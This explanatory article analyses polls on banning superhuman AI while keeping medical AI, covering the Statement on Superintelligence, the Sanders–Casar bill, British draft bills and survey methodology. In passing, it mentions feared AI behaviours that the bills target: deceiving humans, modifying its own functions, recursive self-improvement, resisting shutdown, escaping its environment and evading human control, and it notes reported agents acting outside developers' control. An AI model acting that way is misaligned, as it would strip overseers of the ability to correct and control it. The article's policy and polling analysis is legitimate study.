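# Public opinion on banning superhuman AI and on medical AI

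## What a ban with a medical exemption assumes about voters

Some lawmakers and campaigners want to ban superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) but keep AI in medicine, and they count on voters to want both. Since 2023 pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked whether governments should stop companies from building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Pollsters have also asked whether people want AI to search for new drugs, read scans and help doctors diagnose patients.

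Superhuman AI is AI that exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Campaigners and pollsters also call it superintelligence or smarter-than-human AI, but their definitions differ. Medical AI is AI that people use to find drugs or to detect, diagnose or treat disease. It may be a narrow tool, such as a program that only looks for tumours in mammograms, or one use of a general system, such as a chatbot that also drafts contracts and writes software. A carve-out is an exemption from a ban, here for narrow or medical AI. Someone who supports a ban or halt on superhuman AI and also supports medical AI holds a split view.

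### What two proposals would forbid

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the statement and released a poll alongside it. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Support for the statement crosses political lines. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories include conservative commentator Steve Bannon, former national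 security official Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

The second condition makes public opinion part of the test for lifting the ban, but the Statement does not specify who would measure it or how much support would count as strong. The conditions also change what signers are endorsing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describes the proposal in Hardin's release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

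The other proposal is a bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) had quoted the Statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. The new bill differs from the Statement on the main point because its ban is permanent. Even if scientists reached a consensus or the public mood changed, the ban would remain unless Congress repealed it.

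The sponsors also propose a temporary pause on "advanced AI", a wider class of system than the permanent ban covers. The pause would last until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill also bans systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar wants to stop recursive self-improvement,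 in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, applied the term to a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general level. A general system that only equals people across a broad range of tasks would meet the early definition but might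 not meet the later one. Neither version makes clear whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field. The Statement sets a higher bar than either because it refers to "all humans".

In public the sponsors use looser language. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes a post in which Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Casar called it an "AI superweapon" in an interview published by the radio station WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). These descriptions include the harm in the definition, so pollsters who used them would not learn whether voters would also ban a superhuman system that engineers can control.

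The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a similar bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would also prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

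### Where medical AI stands in them

Neither proposal appears to have a medical exemption. The Statement has no room for one. The bill's one-page summary and the release of 23 September contain no exemption for medical or scientific AI, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a later account of the main provisions, lists none. Short summaries leave clauses out, so this is only weak evidence about the full text, which the sponsors published with the September release.

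The backers accommodate medicine by limiting the ban's scope. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reported. At a conference, he also asked for a pause on only the most advanced systems, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. The Statement's backers go further and present medical tools as the alternative to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, says in Hardin's release that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine but not a race to smarter-than-human AI. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants rapid work on tools "that help cure diseases".

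A narrow medical tool such as the mammogram program needs no exemption from the ban on superintelligence, because it doesn't exceed humans across most domains. General systems are a harder case. Tom's Guide reads the bill as leaving existing chatbots alone unless they have dangerous capabilities or meet certain technical requirements. The next generation of general models would be subject to the pause and then the approval process, so hospitals and drug companies hoping to use them would have to wait like everyone else. A superhuman system would be illegal even if its owner used it only for cancer research, because the definitions are based on a system's capabilities rather than its use. Under the early wording, instructing a general model to answer only medical questions would not have exempted it either if someone could easily remove the instruction and restore its general abilities.

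The ban on precursors may even cover some narrow tools. A model that predicts how poisonous a molecule is helps chemists design safe drugs, but it could also help them design weapons. Whether such a model "uplifts" weapon design depends on the bill's wording and how the new department interprets it.

A medical exemption would have to be defined by use ("any system, for medical research") or by type of system ("any system that performs only medical tasks"). An exemption by use would let a laboratory build the kind of system the ban is meant to prevent, as long as the purpose was medical. An exemption by type would keep the ban intact but limit medicine to narrow tools. Voters who say they want an exemption for medicine could have either in mind.

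### Four claims about voters

A politician who promises a ban on superhuman AI and continued progress in medical AI, and who expects the promise to be popular, relies on four claims:

1. A majority wants the ban.
2. A majority wants medical AI.
3. Largely the same people want both.
4. They still want both when someone tells them that the two may conflict.

Each claim could be false even if the ones before it are true. When the WYSO interviewer asked Casar whether his bill had support, he cited a poll on banning superintelligence by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. Such a poll is evidence only about claim 1.

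Majority support for a ban and majority support for medical AI don't together establish claim 3, because the two majorities may only partly overlap. In a made-up example, 60% support a ban and 60% want medical AI. If the same people give both answers, 60% of the population holds the split view. If all 40% who don't support the ban want medical AI, only 20% holds it. In general, if the two shares are *a* and *b*, the overlap is between *a* + *b* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two shares. Two separate polls therefore guarantee a majority for the combination only when their shares add up to more than 150%. Otherwise, someone has to ask the same people both questions.

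Claim 4 is the hardest of the set. A person can hold the split view sincerely because they picture two different machines, a scanner in a hospital and a runaway AI in a data center. They then see no trade-off between the two, and the Statement's backers mostly share this view. The actor Stephen Fry says in Hardin's release that there is "simply no need" for superintelligence in order to get the most from AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also signed, is more cautious on this point in the same release. He expects frontier systems to surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and grants that these advances "could unlock solutions to major global challenges" as well as carrying significant risks. If he is right about the benefits, a ban would mean losing some of them, and these may include benefits to patients.

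Nobody knows how much a ban would conflict with medical progress. Narrow tools might deliver most of the medical gains, or the biggest gains might need a system that can read the whole literature, plan experiments and learn from the results. A pollster who wants to test claim 4 therefore has to describe a conflict whose size is in dispute. Respondents would likely answer differently if told "a ban might slow some medical research" than if told "a ban would delay a cure for cancer". The bill's temporary pause raises this problem sooner than its permanent ban does, because the pause would hold back general systems that companies are developing now.

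### How surveys can test the claims

The quality of the evidence depends first on who answers. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for payment. Panels are cheap and fast, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that are relevant to the subject. For example, people who often take online surveys may well feel differently about technology.

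Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of them counts double, and everybody else counts a little less. Weighting corrects only imbalances the pollster can measure. If the young people on a panel are keener on AI than other young people, doubling their weight makes the result less accurate.

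The margin of error describes how far a poll result may be from the true value because of random sampling alone. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way. The margin is larger for smaller groups. For example, if 600 of the 1,000 support a ban and the pollster looks only at how those 600 feel about medical AI, it rises to about 4 points. Weighting usually increases it further. The formula assumes a random sample, so using it for an opt-in panel assumes that the volunteers, once weighted, behave like one. The margin also excludes any error from the wording of the question.

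A survey's topline, the published table with the exact text of each question and the overall percentages, is enough to check claims 1 and 2. It can't establish claim 3, even when one survey asked both questions, because it lists each question separately. Claim 3 requires a cross-tabulation, which shows how people who gave a certain answer to one question answered another.

Most polls on a ban use a single-proposal question, which asks whether people support or agree with one proposal and offers no alternative. Such questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Acquiescence especially distorts estimates of the split view, because holding that view means agreeing with both proposals. If one respondent in ten agrees with anything, all of those people will say yes to both the ban and medical AI, and the pollster will count them as holding the split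 view. A pollster can detect acquiescence by giving a random half of the sample the opposite proposal and checking whether many of them agree with that too.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, such as a ban that may delay some treatments and continued development under safety rules. It keeps respondents from simply agreeing with a single proposal, and it's the natural format for claim 4. But it gives whoever writes the alternatives a lot of influence over the results, and it can make people with no settled view pick a side.

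Conditional wording, such as a ban "until proven safe", can win agreement both from people who never want superhuman AI and from people who are looking forward to a safe version. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the United States may need a temporary pause, even one of several years, but he opposes the bill as announced on 3 September because its ban is permanent and unilateral. A pollster who asked him about a halt "until proven safe" might well record him as a supporter. A yes to that wording is therefore decent evidence of support for something like the Statement, but much weaker evidence of support for the Sanders–Casar ban.

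## Polls that ask about a ban or halt on its own

In March 2023 the polling firm Public First asked 2,052 Americans whether each of several possible AI policies was a good or a bad idea. "Banning new research into AI" was called a good idea by 24% and a bad one by 48%, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). A year later, a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the Center for Data Innovation's *2024 state of ai uk* (2024) that more British adults called a bad idea than a good one.

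A ban on all AI research would also stop research on medical AI. Other pollsters have asked about narrower or shorter measures, such as a ban on superhuman systems only or a six-month pause. In all the polls below, supporters of these proposals outnumber opponents.

### Pauses and slowdowns in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. At the start of April the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about the idea. After reading a message in favour of it, 69% supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" and 13% opposed it. YouGov asked again with smaller samples and partly different text. According to the AI Impacts catalogue, 58% were in favour and 23% against later in April, 56% and 20% in June, and 58% and 19% in August.

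Respondents have to guess which AI "some kinds" refers to. Because the pause would last only six months, someone could support it and still look forward to superhuman AI a year later.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a more balanced question the same month. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, while Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly explained why others disagreed. It estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. The 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel. Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each demographic group, then combined the groups in proportion to their size in the population. Like ordinary weighting, this method can't correct for differences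 between panel members and other people in the same demographic group.

About 48% of the survey's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, and those who clearly expected more good were especially likely to oppose the pause. Since this 48% and the 51% who supported a pause add up to less than 100%, the two groups need not overlap at all. The survey is therefore a reason not to assume that the same people want to stop AI and expect a lot from it. The question was about AI's effects in general, so the answers are only weak evidence about views on medical AI.

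In July the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that campaigns for regulation of AI's most extreme risks, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters. Its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reports that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Impacts catalogue also gives 72% for slowing down, but 12% for speeding up. The 8% in the press release may come from a neighbouring question, on which 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up.

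Whichever figure is right, the 72% is support for slowing AI down, not for stopping it. Voters chose between two statements, one that "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and one that we should speed up both. The catalogue lists no middle option. Public First had offered one in March, when 39% wanted AI to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. The four months between the polls may explain part of the gap between 33% and 72%, but the lack of a middle option probably explains some of it too.

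The July survey also asked the same voters about stronger measures. It found that 62% agreed it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 26% disagreed. Fewer, 49%, supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and 25% opposed it. So at least 13% of these voters thought it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress but did not support a legally enforced pause. The comparison is fairly reliable because the sample, pollster and week were the same.

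### Bans on smarter-than-human AI

The Sentience Institute studies how people see the minds and moral standing of machines. Between May and July 2023, it surveyed 1,099 American adults from several commercial online panels for a supplement to its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62.9% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64.4% supported a ban on data centers large enough to train such systems. Majorities also supported a six-month pause under both framings of the question.

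Respondents saw definitions of "robots/AIs" and of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but not of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Among those who expected AGI, the median forecast was that it would arrive within two years. Some respondents may therefore have wanted to ban something not much stronger than the chatbots they knew.

The supplement asked about five bans, and the one on smarter-than-human AI had the least support, at 62.9%. Support was 72.3% for banning robot-human hybrids, 71.1% for banning AI-enhanced humans and 69.5% for banning sentient AI. Some of the support for banning smarter-than-human AI probably comes from a general dislike of strange technology that has little to do with intelligence or loss of control.

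Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes to survey questions, may also explain part of the support for a ban, and the answers show some signs of it. In the same supplement, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These shares add up to 105.1%, so at least 5% agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile. But only 26.8% supported legal rights for robots and AIs, so acquiescence can't account for most of the support for a ban.

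The surrounding questions may matter more. The institute asked about three of the five bans twice in 2023, in its main survey in April and May and in the supplement, with different people each time. Support for banning sentient AI was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement, roughly twice the difference that sampling error would normally produce. Support for the other two bans was also higher in the supplement, by about 5 points each. Anthis and colleagues point out that the supplement focused more on risks to humans, which may have made people warier. Only the supplement included the ban on smarter-than-human AI. If the main survey had included it and the gap had been similar, support would have been between 55% and 58%. This is guesswork, but it suggests that a majority would still support the ban if the surrounding questions focused less on risk.

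The institute meant its supplements to be one-time surveys, so it didn't plan to repeat the question about smarter-than-human AI. Only the question about the pace of AI allows a rough comparison with a later survey. In the 2023 supplement, 48.9% called the pace too fast, 30.0% fine and 2.5% too slow, and 18.6% weren't sure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said "too fast" in a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Almost everyone in the later survey gave an opinion, and among the people who gave one in 2023, 60% said "too fast". Much of the 15-point difference between the surveys may therefore come from fewer people being unsure.

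In the supplement, 71.0% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", so at least 22% of respondents backed a slowdown without having called the pace too fast. Many of them may have been unsure about the pace and wanted to be careful. That position is reasonable, but a good opposing argument might change their minds.

In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute used YouGov again to survey 1,118 voters, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, and 63% thought that regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI. The institute gave this result to the news site Vox first, according to the news summary *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should*. The institute's own press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, omits the 63% but reports that 67% wanted to restrict the power of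 AI models, which a government could do without preventing superintelligence. The release also describes the institute's core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". A sponsor with that aim has an incentive to ask questions that bring out concern, but the Sentience Institute found almost exactly the same percentage with different panels.

### The British polls

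ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill, commissioned a YouGov poll run on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% support an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 60% think public policy should prevent AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities outright. 74% want policy to prevent AI from acquiring them *rapidly*. So at least 14% of these voters object to the speed but do not back outright prevention, and a slow, supervised route to superhuman AI might suit them.

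A general slowdown was less popular than the ban, with 57% supporting slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 24% opposing it. If the answers reflected only how cautious voters were about AI in general, the milder measure should have won more support. One explanation is that voters had different AI systems in mind for the two questions. A general slowdown would affect the AI that they or their employers use, while a ban on superhuman AI would take away nothing they have. The split view depends on people making this kind of distinction, but the poll is only weak evidence that they do.

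ControlAI published the share of people who opposed the slowdown, but for the ban it published only the share who supported it. For some other proposals it published the share of "don't know" answers, which was 18% for registering large training runs and 20% for regulating how companies create models. If a similar share were undecided about the treaty, opposition would be around 20%.

YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% AI that could improve itself recursively, and 75% AI that could break out of its environment. Halting the *quick* development of superintelligence was supported by 73%. People were readier to ban a frightening behaviour than a level of ability, though the difference between 60% and 63% is small. A pollster who uses the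 looser language of Sanders and Casar should therefore expect more support than one who asks only about intelligence.

BGR's opinion piece *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* calls a British ban futile because other countries would build the technology anyway. ControlAI's 2023 question about a treaty largely avoids this objection, and support for the treaty was also 60%. Either British respondents don't care much whether other countries join a ban, or they don't think about it when they answer.

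The Center for Data Innovation reports that only 21% of UK adults think trying to create superintelligence is a good idea, and that 40% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. People can think something unwise without wanting to make it illegal, and the 60% who would prohibit it are well below the 79% who didn't call it a good idea.

### The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill

Before September 2026, polls asked Americans about a ban that no leading politician had proposed. Axios calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and he and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. On 9 September, Data for Progress released a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reports support of 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

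The poll's question combines a temporary pause on advanced AI development with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question. Gary Marcus, who could accept a temporary pause but opposes the permanent ban, would have had to approve or reject both together. So would someone who wants superintelligence banned but sees no need to delay the next generation of ordinary models. The 68% could overstate support for the permanent ban, if many people said yes for the sake of the pause, or understate it, if many said no because of the pause, and there is no way to tell which from this question.

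Support may also depend on how the question described the banned programs. Common Dreams, which reports the result without quoting the question, describes them as capable of both surpassing human cognition and resisting attempts to shut them down. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders treats these as separate grounds for a ban, so a system that surpasses human intelligence would be illegal even if it shut down on command. If Data for Progress asked about a machine that does both, its question covered less than the bill, and the British results suggest that it would have attracted more support. The voters were also judging the bill as first announced, before the sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence. Common Dreams doesn't say whether the question named Sanders. The 63% support among Republicans would be remarkable if it did, but if it didn't, some of them might change their minds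 on learning whose bill it is.

Within a week, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico and found much less support for a halt. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% thought "we should pause AI development to mitigate risks", 31% thought development should continue, and 22% didn't know. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes it as a pause on "more advanced AI models". Undecided respondents explain only part of the difference, since support without them is 61% in the Politico poll and 73% in the Data for Progress poll. Public First asked all adults rather than likely voters, offered continued development as an alternative, and did not ask about the permanent ban. Any of these differences could explain the remaining 12 points.

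### What would stop, and for how long

The table lists the main results by date. "Neither" is the share left after support and opposition, so it includes neutral answers as well as "don't know". A dash means only the share in favour is available.

| Poll | What would stop | For how long | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, US, March 2023 | All new AI research | No end given | 24% | 48% | 28% |
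| YouGov, US, early April 2023 | "Some kinds" of AI development | Six months | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Certain kinds of AI research | A pause, as in the open letter | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Anthis and colleagues, US, May–July 2023 | Superhuman AI | No end given | 63% | – | – |
| YouGov, US, July 2023 | Nothing; all AI would slow down | No end given | 72% | 12% | 16% |
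| YouGov, US, July 2023 | Advanced AI research | A pause of no stated length | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| YouGov, US, September 2023 | Superhuman AI | No end given | 63% | – | – |
| YouGov, Britain, October 2023 | Superhuman AI, by treaty | No end given | 60% | – | – |
| YouGov, Britain, October 2023 | Only a rapid arrival of superhuman AI | No end given | 74% | – | – |
| YouGov, UK, January 2025 | Superhuman AI | No end given | 60% | – | – |
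| Data for Progress, US, September 2026 | Advanced AI and superhuman AI | Until a regulator has set rules; for ever | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Public First, US, September 2026 | More advanced AI models | A pause of no stated length | 48% | 31% | 22% |

Four of the results lie between 68% and 74%, but they do not all show that about seven in ten people want to stop AI. The 69% supported a pause that would have ended within the year, the 72% wanted AI development to slow down, and the 74% did not want superhuman AI to come too fast. Only the 68% came from a question that included a permanent ban, and that question also included a pause. A government could do what the first three groups wanted and still allow a company to build superhuman AI a few years later.

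The results for a ban on superhuman AI alone agree much better. All four are between 60% and 63%, although the polls covered two countries, had three sponsors and spanned about 20 months. YouGov conducted three of the polls and all four used online panels, so the results are less independent than they look. They are still decent evidence for the first of the four claims about voters, that a majority wants the ban, as long as "the ban" means no superhuman AI for the time being.

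Support for a ban or pause seems to depend heavily on what it would stop. Support is 24% for banning all new AI research, 49% for an enforced pause on advanced research, and 60% to 63% for a ban on superhuman AI. The polls ran in different months and used different wording, so the steps between these figures mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest is too large to be explained by wording alone. That gap fits the split view well, in which people reject a ban on all AI but accept one on superhuman systems. It also fits the view that people readily support banning things that nobody has yet. The popularity of a ban on robot-human hybrids supports this second explanation.

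The evidence is weakest on how long a ban should last. None of these polls asks about a permanent ban on superhuman AI by itself. People who want only a temporary ban can say yes to a question with no end date, just as they can to one about a ban "until proven safe". Transformer reported in 2025 that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, less than half of the 64% whom the Future of Life Institute counted as opposed to developing it either now or ever. The 30% may be more relevant to a politician defending the Sanders–Casar bill, whose ban has no end date.

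Questions about a single proposal are most useful for comparisons within one survey, because the same people answer every question and any tendency to say yes affects all their answers. The drops from 72% to 49% in the July 2023 survey and from 74% to 60% in Britain are therefore better evidence of what people want than any of those percentages alone.

These questions are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, 72% said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Judging by the published wordings, respondents could also support a ban without considering delayed medicines, a lead for China or other ways of making AI safe. When the AI Policy Institute offered likely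 voters an alternative in a June 2026 poll, published as *The AI Safety Majority*, 66% chose mandatory safety standards and 21% chose an outright ban.

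## Polls that offer a choice between a ban and other rules

The 66% to 21% result comes from one of three questions in which the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two policies. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which catch respondents who click without reading. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 545 people.

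### Three policies in pairs

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of the options. With no regulation, companies would face no new requirements and users would be fully responsible for illegal activity. With mandatory standards, which the institute calls "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These measures would have to keep people from using AI to create bioweapons and keep AI from evading human control. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until further research proved them safe.

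The ban has no exemption for medicine, and none of the survey's 35 questions mentions medical uses of AI, so the answers can't show whether an exemption would have made the ban more popular.

The institute also asked three parallel questions about data centers in the respondent's own community. The table gives all six results.

| Choice offered | Preferred option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
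| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Local data centers with AI guardrails or with no AI rules | Guardrails, 73% | No AI rules, 6% | 20% |
| No new local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | No data centers, 57% | No AI rules, 21% | 22% |
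| Local data centers with AI guardrails, or no new ones | Guardrails, 47% | No data centers, 38% | 15% |

The first three rows rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Standards beat both of the other policies, so the results do not form the circle that majority votes on pairs of options can produce, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The pairs also limit how many people can have the ban as their first choice. Anyone who likes the ban best should pick it over standards, so at most 21% rank it first. By the same reasoning, at most 8% rank no regulation first. Some of the 21% might have the odd ranking of no regulation first, then the ban, then standards, but at most 8% can, because only 8% chose no regulation over standards. So if every voter ranked the three policies consistently, between 13% and 21% put the ban first. Between 44% and 66% chose standards in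 both pairs that included them.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) counts all 1,007 respondents under each of these questions, so the same people answered all of them. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over standards. They make up at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation.

When the alternative to the ban was standards instead of no regulation, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats, from 60% to 19% among independents and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The drop varied more by education than by party affiliation. Voters with and without a college degree were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation, at 63%, but 25% of those without a degree chose it over standards, compared with 13% of graduates. Graduates may have paid more attention to the long description of the standards,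 or they may trust regulators more.

Earlier polls by the institute found similar support for standards. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, voters preferred standards to no regulation by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races and by 81% to 8% in toss-up House districts. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports a poll that offered four approaches, from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. In that poll, 80% chose mandated safety measures with a government board to certify new models. That leaves at most 20% for a pause, close to the 21% who chose the ban in June 2026.

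### Why 82% and 21% can come from the same voters

In the June survey, 82% of voters also agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them, while 8% disagreed. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with this statement and chosen standards over a ban.

One reason is that the statement is about AI that is smarter than humans, while the ban would apply to anything more powerful than what companies have already built. A voter who expects several more generations of useful models before AI becomes superhuman can consistently agree with the statement and reject the ban. The survey's ban is also much broader than the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. It is closer to the bill's temporary pause, since it would stop a slightly better chatbot as well as a superintelligence.

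The way the standards were described probably matters too. The description says they would protect against bioweapons and keep AI from evading human control, which is what the 82% had asked for. The descriptions of the ban and of no regulation mention no dangers, so voters had to work out what a ban would protect them from. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of these three questions mentions a drawback of standards, such as slower progress. A voter who read quickly could easily have concluded that standards offered all the safety of a ban without any drawbacks.

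Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may also have raised the 82%. The institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements in favour of controlling AI, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. It did not give half the sample a reversed statement, so there is no way to tell how many would have agreed with either version. Support was lower when voters read arguments on both sides of a proposal: 71% for mandatory safety tests before release, 65% for a formal review process and 59% for government testing focused on national security. Because the proposals differ, this comparison is only weak evidence that people agree more readily when they haven't read opposing arguments.

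The statement could also describe a rule that companies ought to follow voluntarily, while the ban is a law.

The 63% who chose the ban over no regulation help to separate these explanations. Support is 19 points lower at 63% than at 82%, but the systems in question, the format and the legal force all differ between those two results. It is a further 42 points lower at 21%, where little differs except the alternative. So the alternative seems to account for most of the gap. This split is rough, because no regulation is so unpopular that it may have pushed people towards the ban. With a less unpopular alternative, the first drop would have been bigger and the second smaller.

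The order of the questions could also have contributed. If voters saw them in the published order, they chose between standards and no regulation, with most picking standards, just before they chose between standards and the ban. Some may have stuck with standards to be consistent.

### The same ban with two different alternatives

The institute changed a few words of the AI ban between the two questions. The data-center questions are a cleaner test because both use the same wording for the ban, under which companies could not build new data centers in the respondent's community.

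When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. Only 38% chose the same ban when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with job protections for workers. At least 19% of voters therefore chose the ban only in the first case. Support for the ban fell by similar amounts among Democrats (19 points), Republicans (20) and independents (18).

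The order of the two options is unlikely to explain the drop. In the published text, the ban comes second in the question where it got 57% and first in the one where it got 38%. People answering on a screen tend, if anything, to favour the option they read first, which would have helped the ban in the latter question.

Support for the data-center ban fell by 19 points, less than half the fall for the AI ban. A likely reason is that people object to data centers on grounds that rules for AI do not address. The guardrails in the question would not make a data center quieter or reduce its use of water and electricity, so people who oppose it on those grounds have no reason to change their answer. Someone who wants to ban more powerful AI because it might escape control has more reason to switch if the alternative is rules meant to keep it under control.

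More respondents chose guardrails than the data-center ban, 47% to 38%. The margin of error on that 9-point lead is about 8 points, larger than the margin on either share alone, so the lead is only just outside it. The evidence for the 19-point drop is much stronger than the evidence that guardrails are really ahead.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

In September 2026, after a summer of warnings about AI agents acting outside their developers' control, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether companies should stop AI development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed it up. It interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% said companies should stop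 developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Another 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The remaining 4% presumably gave no opinion.

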